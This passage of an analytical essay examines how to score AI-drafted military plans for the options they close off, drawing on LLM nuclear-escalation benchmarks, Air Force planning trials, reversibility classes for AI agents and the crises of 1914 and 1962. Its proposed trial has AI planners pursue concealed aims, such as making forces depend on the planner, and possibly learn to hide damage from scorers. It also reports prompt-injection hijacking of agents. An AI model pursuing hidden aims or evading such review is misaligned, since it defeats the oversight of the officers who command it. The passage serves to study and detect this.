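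Models look much more restrained when they answer single questions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model.

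GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. Payne counted nuclear use per game, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28 per cent over 16 turns. That is higher than GPT-5.2's rate in games without a deadline but far below its rate in games with one. The rest of the difference may come from the opponent, the deadlines and the rule that rewarded escalation, none of which were present in the single questions.

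The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that scores one plan has therefore learned little about what the planner would propose if asked again. The staff could ask for five plans without saying why, since one of them might be the comparable rival it needs to calculate excess loss, though all five might still serve the same hidden aim.

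Multiple-choice questions can hide a model's tendency to keep options open. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, the alternatives the models wrote often combined listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy with a fallback held in reserve. Payne's ladder had no action of that kind. Jensen's benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether officers would have been more consistent or more cautious than the models.

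In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) changed only the language of the prompt. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. In one version, the country was already certain to win, so a launch would destroy the opponent for no strategic gain. With English prompts, launch rates in this version ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 and three other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs.

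The language the model reasoned in seems to have mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37 per cent when he told it to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

This version of the game comes close to showing excess loss, because holding back would have won just as surely and left the opponent in existence. But it was the last round, so the winner had no later orders to protect. The prompt also presented the decision as an academic game in which the leadership expected to win, and it did not mention civilians. The high launch rates are therefore weak evidence of how a real staff's planner would behave. The difference between languages is more useful, because allies who work in different languages could get different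 plans from the same system.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released successors to all three models in Payne's games, and to the GPT and Claude models in the two later studies. The percentages therefore come from systems that a headquarters would probably no longer choose. It would have to run such tests on its own planner, with its own instructions and in its own working language, and repeat them after each update.

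### AI drafts in planning staffs

Trials with military staffs have mostly measured speed and whether a plan would work. In the second of the U.S. Air Force's DASH trials, AI tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the tools were about as accurate as people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that some of the plans were wrong, and that a general expected people would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

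Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes per solution, an officer would need more than 200 hours to review one company's output, so the list has to be shortened first. If the planner shortens it, the staff may never see the plans that keep the most options open.

The third trial, in September 2025, tested tools from six companies and one Air Force team on problems such as protecting a drifting warship. In an official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the tools took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

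The Air Force's comparison of AI tools with human planners makes the software look more capable than it is. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new material and very little time. The company with the best tool had reworked all the briefing data so that its software could read it. The officer in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that troops can carry out.

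That officer also told Henley that exploring many courses of action and carrying out only some of them keeps options open. This is true until the commander decides. After that, the remaining options depend on the plan the troops have carried out. Having many drafts may not help, because 300 drafts for the same river crossing could all begin by destroying the same bridge. Before the third trial, he had said the tools would help show "opportunity gain/loss", which is closer to an option-loss score. The published results give speed and viability but no figures for lost opportunities.

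A plausible draft can also weaken the review meant to catch its faults. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025, in which a team asked an AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan because "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

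In another exercise that month, students wrote a policy on a Chinese cyber-attack without considering Taiwan. The AI system did not raise it either, because neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and two exercises cannot show how common either problem is. The second problem suggests that an AI assistant may not notice what is missing from a list of later orders.

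*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026), published in War on the Rocks, warns that orderly drafts can hide choices. Denzel is a planner at U.S. Forces Japan, which has military, diplomatic and policy duties under different authorities. His team asked language models, including a version of Claude Sonnet, to organise these duties into a single campaign design. Each draft was coherent and easy to defend, but each gave one role priority over another, though no one had decided that it should. The planners eventually advised the commander to keep three separate roles.

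Denzel's account is only one practitioner's, but the problem he describes could distort an option-loss score. Suppose a plan assigns the reserve battalion both to support the main attack and to cover a withdrawal. An officer estimating the chance of a withdrawal would count the battalion as available, although by then it may be fighting elsewhere, so the table would show an option that the plan had already removed. Estimators should list the units that each later order needs and check what else the plan has those units doing that day.

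Longer drafts make such conflicts harder to find. Small Wars Journal, an online military publication, described a staff exercise in which intelligence and executive summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages grew to an average of 20 with AI help. A brigade staff whose account was published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, gave AI only a minor role in developing courses of action. But it had a tool write pointed questions about the plan, such as what would happen to artillery support if the main attack broke through half an hour early. Officers could use such questions to test a planner's proposal, preferably with a different AI system writing the questions from the one that wrote the proposal.

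### The missing experiment

No one seems to have run a trial yet in which officers score AI-written plans for the options commanders would lose, and some of the plans serve a concealed aim. Such a trial would show whether the score helps officers find the plans with a concealed aim more often than ordinary review does. A rough version would need about 120 officers for a day or two.

The experimenters would write 40 unclassified scenarios and have a language model produce two plans for each. The model would receive only the mission for the first plan, and would also receive a concealed aim for the second, such as making the force's communications depend on the planner. The two plans should have nearly the same chance of success in simulation, because otherwise reviewers could identify the second kind just by looking for bad plans. Each scenario would also include a plan written by a human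 staff, so that reviewers could calculate excess loss.

Some of the honest plans should close options for good reasons, as when a defender burns a bridge to deter an attack. Without them, the trial would underestimate how often false alarms occur. A few of the concealed aims, such as favouring one supplier's equipment, should leave the commander's options intact, because the score will probably miss these and the trial should measure how often.

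The officers would form three groups of 40. Each officer would review eight plans from different scenarios. Four of the plans would have a concealed aim, but the officers would not know how many did. The first group would review the plans in the ordinary way, and the second would do the same with extra time. The third would spend that extra time estimating attainabilities and calculating the option-loss score with the planner on and off. Every officer would then say which plans needed investigation. If the third group did better than the first but no better than the second, the improvement would be due to the extra time rather than the score.

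The numbers come from a standard calculation with assumed rates. It assumes that officers with extra time but no score catch 40 per cent of the plans with concealed aims. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 60 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group must make about 97 independent judgements of such plans. Because one officer's judgements tend to resemble each other, allowing for a correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 126. Detecting a fall in false alarms from 30 to 15 per cent requires about 157 judgements of honest plans per group, with the same allowance. Forty officers per group, each judging four plans of each kind, provide 160 judgements of each kind.

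Half the plans in this trial would have a concealed aim, surely far more than in real use, so the experimenters would have to recalculate how often an alarm is right at lower base rates. In half of the scenarios, they should also tell the planner how the scoring works, to see whether it learns to hide the damage. That comparison would rest on half as many judgements, so it would detect only a large difference.

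The trial should check the officers' estimates as well as their verdicts. For ten of the plans, the experimenters could simulate the situation after the plan had run, switch off the planner and have a staff attempt each later order 25 times. This would measure each order's attainability to within about 0.2, which is accurate enough to detect an error as large as giving a hopeless withdrawal a 0.8 chance of success.

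Experimenters can most easily give a model an aim through its prompt, but a model used for real planning would more probably acquire one in training and might pursue it less obviously. If the score works in the first trial, the experimenters should repeat the trial with a model trained to have the aim before any headquarters relies on the result.

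## How armed forces and AI operators already grade reversibility

Nobody has run that trial, but officers already do some of what it would require. Planning staffs have to consider what a force could do next, and specialists in space and cyber warfare distinguish temporary from lasting damage. For AI agents, two software researchers have proposed a five-step scale of reversibility.

### Flexibility in planning doctrine

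Under American joint doctrine, the shared guidance for operations involving more than one service, a good course of action accomplishes the mission, leaves the force flexible enough to deal with unforeseen events, and positions it for later operations. Staffs assess the last two qualities by judgement.

A staff first checks that each course of action is adequate, feasible, acceptable, complete and distinct from the others. It may then mark the remaining courses against criteria it chooses, which often include flexibility. A flexibility mark can hide which options a course would close off. Suppose one course gets 3 out of 5 because it would make a ceasefire hard to observe, and another gets 3 because it would make it hard to shift forces. The commander sees equal marks, although the first loss is a matter for the government.

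The edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* that replaced the 2011 one requires combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as space) to offer senior leaders several feasible options. Like the many drafts in the Air Force trials, these options give leaders a choice only until they approve a plan. The edition also requires planners to identify operational and strategic risk for decision makers, and a staff could include lost options among those risks.

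Decision points are more directly useful for scoring. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* calls for planning that integrates timelines, decision points and authorities across commands. If a commander must decide on day 12 whether to commit the reserve, estimators should judge the later orders just before and just after that decision. The staff should also add some dates, because a planner that chose every decision point could pick the days when its plan looked least harmful.

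Outsiders cannot easily check which edition of the American Joint Publication 5-0 is in force. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* reports an update in December 2020, but only holders of a government access card can see the full list of current publications. *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on developing doctrine, sets out a 300-day process for revisions and a 100-day process for changes, so a later edition may exist. NATO's doctrine is easier to check because anyone can read its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which took effect in June 2026. The U.S. Army War College issued a handbook that August, but it offers ideas to planners of theatre-wide campaigns and does not bind them.

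Even the current edition would not oblige a commander to keep options open. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, joint doctrine is official advice and the commander's judgement is paramount in all situations. This discretion is sensible because commanders sometimes have good reason to give up an option. But it means two commanders can both follow doctrine while accepting very different losses of options, and neither has to quantify them.

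### Jamming and debris in space

A jammer drowns out a satellite's signal with noise on the same frequency. When the operator switches the jammer off, the signal comes back. A missile that hits the satellite leaves fragments travelling at orbital speed, which can damage anything that crosses their path, including the attacker's own satellites. In a 2007 test, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites, and much of the debris is still in orbit.

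The U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting* (2025), a framework for planners, describes strikes on satellites, or on the ground stations and launch sites that support them, as "reversible or nonreversible". It treats reversibility as separate from whether a strike is kinetic, meaning that it uses physical impact. A powerful laser, for example, can permanently blind a satellite's sensor without any physical impact.

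The Space Force advises planners to work out how much damage they need, since a temporary disruption may be enough. It also has its own reason to avoid debris, because American forces rely heavily on space. Its framework therefore describes a situation in which neither side can fully use space as undesirable. Under the framework, actions to gain superiority should not "completely jeopardize" the long-term safety or sustainability of space, but that wording still allows a great deal of damage. The framework has no grades between reversible and nonreversible, and it sets no separate level of approval for irreversible strikes.

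The document is better evidence of a common vocabulary than of what operators do. DefenseScoop's *Space Force publishes new framework for how it will conduct space warfare* reports a general's comment that the service may not yet have capabilities for some of the concepts.

The framework covers deterrence only briefly, and ties it to credible forces and to knowing who carried out an attack. It does not discuss whether reversible attacks deter better, and there are arguments on both sides. An enemy may doubt a threat to create debris, because the debris would also hurt the side that made the threat. A threat to jam the enemy's satellites would be easier to believe, but the enemy might fear it less. Once an attack has begun, jamming has an advantage, because the attacker can offer to stop in return for a concession but cannot offer to restore a destroyed satellite. However, an enemy that has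 just lost the use of its satellites may not know that the effect is temporary, and may respond as if it were the start of something worse.

### Cyberattacks that the attacker can undo

Rowe (2010), in *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, proposed that armed forces design cyberattacks so that the attacker can repair the damage when the fighting stops. He describes four methods. The attacker can encrypt the victim's programs or data and later decrypt them with a key that nobody else has. It can rearrange the data in recorded steps, then undo them in reverse order. It can intercept messages and store them for later delivery. Or it can make a working system display false error messages, and repair the damage mainly by telling the victim that the messages were false.

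An attacker can intercept messages selectively. In one of Rowe's examples, the attacker blocks orders going down the chain of command but lets reports go up. The enemy's leaders then know what is happening but cannot direct their forces. That might suit an attacker who wants to limit the fighting, but it would be a poor choice just before a ceasefire, when those leaders must be able to tell their troops to stop.

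Rowe bases his legal argument on the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibit attacks that the attacker cannot control or that do disproportionate harm to civilians. He thinks cyberattacks tend to be stronger than necessary, because attackers cannot be sure that the software flaws they rely on will still be there. If a reversible attack turns out to be too strong, the attacker can undo part of the damage. Having to pay reparations would also give attackers a financial reason to make the damage cheap to repair.

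Reversibility does not make an unlawful target lawful. Cyberattacks on Georgia accompanied the Russian invasion in August 2008. The Georgians could repair their websites fairly easily afterwards, but Rowe still considers the attacks a clear violation of the laws of war because they targeted civilian organisations.

The Georgian case also shows that repair does not give back lost time. During the attacks, the government could not tell citizens what to do. Rowe gives the more extreme example of a patient on a computer-controlled respirator, who may die during a delay. A self-copying program may also spread to machines that the attacker never intended to damage and does not know to repair.

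The victim also has to trust the attacker to restore everything. Rowe suggests that a neutral third party, such as the United Nations, could hold the decryption key and repair the two sides' systems in alternating stages, so that neither gained much of an advantage. This would protect the victim if the attacker broke its promise, but the key might still fail if the victim had disconnected the damaged machines or made them impossible to restore by loading the wrong backup. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the third party releases the key, a 0.8 chance that the machines can still be reached and a 0.8 chance that the files are intact. If these are independent, the chance of a full repair is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.58, so an attack its designers called reversible would do some permanent damage about two times in five.

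Rowe also asks whether reversible attacks would encourage states to attack more often, because they carry less risk for the attacker. He replies that an attacker still risks outrage, sanctions and retaliation. This answer is not very convincing, since a milder attack would probably provoke less of all three.

Rowe thinks that if Georgia had surrendered midway, the cyberattacks would probably have continued for quite a while, because the organisers had done most of their coordination in advance. A government might therefore order a ceasefire that its own cyber forces could not carry out in time, even if every attack were reversible. The problem could be worse if a planning system ran the attacks. If it alone held the keys and recipes for reversing them, switching it off would make the damage permanent, so the staff should hold copies and practise using them.

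### Five classes for AI agents

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents by how fully somebody could reverse them. An agent acts through software tools that edit files, search databases or send messages. Before each action, a program looks up the action's reversibility class and decides whether to ask a human. The examples in the table are simplified.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
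|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table that the agent can delete, leaving a trace | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
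| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act without a human's authorisation |

The program that Waghmare and Sufi tested asks a human about every action in R2, R3 or R4. For R0 and R1, it leaves the operator's existing permissions in place. An action with several effects gets the highest class that applies to any of them, and an action the program does not recognise counts as R4.

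R1 applies only if somebody has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted message fails the third condition if an outsider has already read it.

Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversible actions can still be harmful. An action that an agent can compensate for may do serious harm, waste time or affect people before the compensation arrives. They therefore do not offer the classes as a replacement for judging how severe an action is or whether the agent has authority to take it.

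Undoing an action can also cause harm. In eight tests, an agent edited a file, somebody else edited it afterward, and the researchers then restored the saved copy, which removed the agent's change but destroyed the other person's work every time. A more careful method, which merged the versions, kept the later work in all eight. In the four cases where both edits had changed the same line, it left the agent's edit in place for a human to sort out. Commanders face the same problem. A battalion that returns to the position it held on Monday may block a road that another brigade has since started using.

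People may also disagree about the classes. Sufi reviewed 150 tools with help from an AI system and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft list for 75 tools, and 67 of the other 73 were higher than the list's. This is not a proper test of agreement, because he approved most of the AI system's suggestions in batches. But some of the differences came from questions that officers would also face, such as who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider has noticed.

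Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Some runs contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that separated reading from writing would have paused 18 of these actions to ask a human. A stricter version of their own program would have paused all 29, because it tracks what the agent has already read and applies stricter checks to anything that could send data out. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

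The stricter version would have produced 1,904 questions in 1,209 runs that contained no attack. Of these runs, 770 had originally succeeded, and only 119 of those (about 15 per cent) would have proceeded without a question. Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the program reduces harm, because a recording cannot show how a human would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

### Reversible steps in an irreversible campaign

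The four fields grade different things, and only the scheme for AI agents has a fixed scale with more than two defined steps.

| Field | What people assess | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Planning doctrine | A whole course of action | Staff judgement, sometimes with marks |
| Space | A type of strike | Reversible or nonreversible |
| Cyber | One attack | Described in words |
| AI agents | One use of a tool | R0 to R4 |

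Grading actions one at a time can miss the loss of an option. Suppose a corps might have to begin a withdrawal in four days and would need both its fuel trucks and its engineers. One order sends the trucks to another sector, and they could return in two days. Another sends the engineers, who could return in three. Either order alone could be reversed in time. But if the only road back can take one convoy at a time, recalling both takes five days, and the corps can no longer withdraw when it needs to. A limit on the loss from each order would not help, because neither order does any damage by itself, unlike the steps in the earlier example of slow loss, which each did a little.

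The stricter program for AI agents checks sequences of actions, but only a kind that its designers already knew to be dangerous, in which an agent reads data and then does something that could send it out. A staff could not write such a rule for every combination of orders in a campaign, because forty orders form 780 pairs, not counting larger groups. It is easier to ask at the end whether the corps could still withdraw, which catches the problem with the road even if nobody had thought of that pair of orders. A staff should therefore calculate the option-loss score for the whole plan rather than add up scores for separate orders.

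The classes would also be too coarse for war. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to the physical state of things in R3 and unrecoverable destruction in R4. Moving a battalion would be at least R3, and firing a shell would be R4. A human would have to approve nearly every order, with little help from the classes in telling which ones mattered. The penalty for failing to restore an earlier state had the same weakness in the software research.

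Existing practice shows that this kind of grading is feasible. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft classes to 536 tools, and a program can look up a tool's class before an agent acts. Space planners have terms that distinguish jamming from debris, and NATO members have agreed on a common planning doctrine. A headquarters that introduced an option-loss score would not have to explain from scratch why later choices matter.

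It is much weaker evidence that grading can find bad plans. In the recorded runs, the stricter program would have asked a human 2,669 questions, of which 29, about 1 per cent, concerned an action that the researchers could link to a successful attack. A few more may have concerned the 18 successful attacks that they could not trace to one action. Hidden instructions were present in 44 per cent of the runs. They are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so an even smaller share of the questions would be useful there. The program also responds to the type of action, not its purpose, so an honest message to a customer and a stolen file sent to a criminal can both be R4.

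Even figures like these seem to be missing for military plans. Rowe's paper is an untested proposal, and neither the Joint Chiefs nor the Space Force appears to have published a comparison of staffs' judgments of how flexible their plans were with what commanders could still do after troops carried them out.

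## Two past crises scored in hindsight

Historical records allow a rough version of that comparison. For a few decisions, historians know which courses of action the leaders considered, what they believed at the time, and sometimes which orders the armed forces could no longer carry out. Two of the best documented are Germany's deployment in August 1914 and the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962. The attainabilities for both crises are guesses, meant to show which judgements the scores depend on.

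### Germany's single plan

In late July 1914, Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Russia prepared to defend the Serbs. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France with Russia. The German deployment plan sent most of the army west to attack France through Belgium and left a weak force facing Russia. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains that the plan relied on Germany mobilising (calling up its troops and moving them into position) faster than Russia. If Russia got too far ahead, Germany would have to divide its army and could not win quickly in the west.

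Under the plan, waiting was therefore a disadvantage even before any troops had moved. On 24 and 25 July, Russia decided to make secret preparations, and the Germans found out. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, believed a war on two fronts was inevitable. In a memorandum of 29 July, translated as *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914), he pressed the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, to mobilise.

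Kaiser Wilhelm II gave the order to mobilise on the afternoon of 1 August. Soon afterwards, the German ambassador in London reported an apparent British offer to keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack it. In *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen* (1914), Moltke recalls that the delighted Kaiser told him to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions. He said the arrangements had taken a year of work, and changing them would produce a disorderly crowd of armed men without food.

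HistoryNet points out that Moltke did not mention the army's other plan, for attacking in the east. But that plan was probably out of date, because a Cambridge University Press book on Moltke says it was scrapped in April 1913. If so, Germany lost most of its ability to turn east sixteen months before the Kaiser asked for it. A review of the plans proposed in August 1914 would have come too late. The army would have had to score the earlier decision to stop maintaining the eastern plan, a decision that probably looked routine at the time.

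Moltke also told the Kaiser that once the deployment was complete, the army could move as many troops east as it liked, so he was calling the change "impossible" only until then. The Kaiser did stop one part of the plan that evening by having an aide order the 16th Division not to enter Luxembourg, although the deployment needed Luxembourg's railways. Moltke refused to sign the written confirmation. Late that night, King George V replied that he knew of no British guarantee, and the Kaiser told Moltke to do as he liked.

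Moltke wrote this account three months later, after losing his command. He was ill, had no documents to consult, and warned that some dates might be wrong. He also had an interest in showing that the Kaiser's demand was unreasonable.

### Scoring the choices of 1 August

In this example, the scorer considers four orders that the German government might have wanted to give in mid-August. They include the written plan, the Kaiser's eastward turn, and a compromise, close to the reply that Berlin drafted to London, in which the army would deploy in the west but not attack France. The figures in the table's "31 July" column describe what Germany could have done the day before it mobilised.

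| Later order | 31 July | Written plan | Deploy, then stop at the frontier | Turn east at once | Do not mobilise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt and negotiate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Send the main force east in good order | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hold off a French attack | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Defeat France before Russia is ready | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Score against 31 July** | – | **0.125** | **0.10** | **0.425** | **0.375** |
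| **Score against the written plan** | – | – | **0.075** | **0.325** | **0.30** |
| **Score against not mobilising** | – | **0.05** | **0** | **0.075** | – |

The written plan has a low figure for negotiation because it included an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège on 5 August. Moltke had inherited a version that also crossed the Netherlands, and he dropped that crossing so that the Dutch would not join Germany's enemies. The army's right wing then had to pass through a narrow gap near Aachen, so it needed Liège quickly. Moltke's change kept open the option of peace with the Dutch but left diplomats less time to try to stop the war.

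Stopping at the frontier loses slightly less than the written plan when both are measured against 31 July. If the written plan is the baseline, stopping appears only to do damage. Moltke seems to have seen it this way, since he objected to signing anything that revoked what the army had prepared.

Every course looks harmless against the third baseline. Turning east at once, which Moltke expected to wreck the army, scores only 0.075. The low figures for not mobilising are based on Moltke's forecast that Russia could then have marched in whenever it wanted and made a later German mobilisation impossible. He may have been right, but he was forecasting what would happen without a plan he wanted, and the Kaiser seems to have had no one else to ask. When Moltke said that he needed the Luxembourg railways, the Kaiser could only tell him to use others.

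### Whether timetables bound the leaders

Historians disagree about how far mobilisation schedules caused the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor called it a "war by timetable", and Barbara Tuchman wrote in 1962 that military schedules dragged leaders forward as they tried to back away. Herwig (2020), in *Let Slip the Dogs of War*, rejects this view. He finds that no government, when deciding on war, mentioned even in passing a timetable that forced its decision. In his account, civilian leaders weighed their choices and chose war, and deployment plans became central only afterwards.

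Moltke's scene with the Kaiser is consistent with Herwig, because it took place after the mobilisation order. A plan that had not forced anyone to go to war could still make it very hard to stop once mobilisation had been ordered. The Tsar's behaviour also suggests that schedules did not bind leaders completely. *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams* recounts that he issued orders to mobilise, withdrew them and issued them again. He then told the Kaiser that stopping was technically impossible.

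Trachtenberg takes a position between the two. He calls the argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a promising negotiation "largely correct". On 30 July, Bethmann had demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution, and Britain was beginning to offer terms. But Trachtenberg warns against taking this too far, because the leaders became interested in negotiating only when the military preparations that made war hard to avoid also convinced them that it was a real danger.

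In the same forum, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the order in which countries mobilised is a distraction, because Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, describes Bethmann as taking a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in the Balkans, which he accepted might spread, in the hope of splitting Germany's opponents.

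This dispute affects the score. Trachtenberg is astonished by how little thought any capital gave to the terms of a settlement. A scorer who concluded that talks had little chance might put "halt and negotiate" at 0.2 on 31 July, 0 under the written plan and 0.1 if the army stopped at the frontier. Measured against 31 July, the written plan would then score 0.075 and stopping would score 0.10, which reverses their order. The test cannot settle this dispute because its result depends on which historian is right.

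Using only what people knew at the time is also hard, because they did not all know or believe the same things. Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win short wars, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. Yet Trachtenberg, citing the historian Stig Förster, notes that studies within the German General Staff had concluded that it could not surround and destroy the French army as the plan required. A scorer who follows those studies might put the chance of defeating France at 0.2 on 31 July and under the written plan, and at 0.1 after a halt. Stopping at the frontier then scores 0.05 instead of 0.10, while the written plan still scores 0.125. A scorer therefore has to say whose knowledge the figures represent.

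### Blockade, air strike or invasion

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers discussed the sites on 20 October, and the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record the arguments. Sixteen missiles were operational and could be fired about eighteen hours after an order. Kennedy expected about fifty to be operational by mid-December if the United States only blockaded Cuba.

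Unlike the Kaiser, Kennedy had prepared alternatives. The Office of the Historian's *October 1962* lists separate papers on a limited air strike and on a blockade. Defence secretary Robert McNamara told the meeting that military planners were working on every recommended course.

Both sides argued about future options. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said this was the last chance to destroy the missiles, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. Using force later, he said, would mean much greater losses. McNamara replied that an air strike would destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. He expected it to kill several thousand Russians and probably lead to an invasion, and he feared the United States would lose control of events.

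Attorney General Robert Kennedy at first repeated the "last chance" argument, then suggested a blockade followed by an air strike if work on the missiles continued. Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the air strike "chapter two" and wanted to see how the Soviets and America's allies reacted before starting it. The president expected to learn within a day or two of starting a blockade whether work on the missiles had stopped. Knowing that would help him choose the next step, which is the economists' argument for waiting.

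Kennedy chose the blockade and directed the armed forces to be ready within three days to strike only the missiles. He also preferred to leave oil shipments out of the blockade at first, so he could add them later. At the next meeting, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of the 506th Meeting of the National Security Council*, participants were still concerned that they might be kept from taking further measures.

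The blockade gave the Soviets time to finish the missiles and sacrificed the advantage of surprise. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon warned that it would make the military task much harder. Soviet bombers were standing in the open on Cuban airfields, and the only explanation Taylor could think of was that nobody expected an attack. Kennedy agreed that the missile threat grew worse each day, and said they might later wish they had acted sooner.

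### Scoring the Cuban choices

Here the later orders arrive on 27 October. An air strike counts as successful if it destroys at least half the missiles. "Avoid a wider war" means the president could still end the confrontation without fighting beyond Cuba.

| Later order | 20 October | Do nothing for a week | Blockade | Air strike | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate the missiles' removal | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
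| Strike the missiles from the air | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Invade Cuba | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Avoid a wider war | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Score against 20 October** | – | **0.15** | **0.15** | **0.375** | **0.45** |
| **Score against doing nothing** | – | – | **0.025** | **0.225** | **0.30** |

The blockade scores best of the three under both baselines, but the size of its loss depends heavily on which baseline is used. Measured against 20 October, half its loss comes from the lower chance of a successful air strike a week later. That half disappears when the blockade is measured against doing nothing, because the Soviets would also have hidden and finished the missiles during a week of inaction. A commander who saw only the 0.025 loss against doing nothing would not know that the blockade had used up valuable time.

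The estimates for invasion are the least reliable, because the advisers mostly discussed it as a consequence of an air strike. The column for doing nothing also rests on little evidence, since nobody at the meeting on 20 October argued for that option. JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) record Kennedy saying two days later that a message from the British prime minister contained the best argument for taking no action.

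Another difficulty is how to score an option that a plan has already used. The table gives a second air strike a chance of 0.3, on the assumption that the surviving missiles would be harder to find. But if the first strike had destroyed most of the missiles, the president would have had little need for a second, so the scorer could reasonably leave the figure at 0.8 and record no loss.

Taylor would probably have changed other figures as well. He thought later strikes would be nearly hopeless, so suppose their chance is 0.1 after a week of either blockade or inaction. He was also less worried about Soviet retaliation than McNamara, so suppose an air strike leaves a 0.7 chance of avoiding a wider war. If the scorer also counts the air strike as an option used successfully, the scores become:

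| Baseline | Blockade | Air strike |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Do nothing for a week | 0.025 | 0.075 |

With these estimates, the air strike looks better when compared with 20 October, while the blockade looks better when compared with doing nothing. The score might have shown that Taylor and McNamara disagreed mainly about how quickly the missiles would become impossible to find and how the Soviets would respond to an attack, though it would not have ended their argument.

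### Known endings and chosen cases

These two crises make the test look good, because a rigid plan preceded a world war in 1914 and a course that kept options open preceded a peaceful Soviet withdrawal in 1962. But two cases are weak evidence, since a coin toss would have had a one-in-four chance of favouring the more flexible course in both.

The crises are not independent evidence either. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls Tuchman's explanation of 1914 mistaken but says it was of considerable value during the Cuban crisis. If her book encouraged American leaders to keep their options open, the Cuban case partly repeats a lesson already drawn from 1914.

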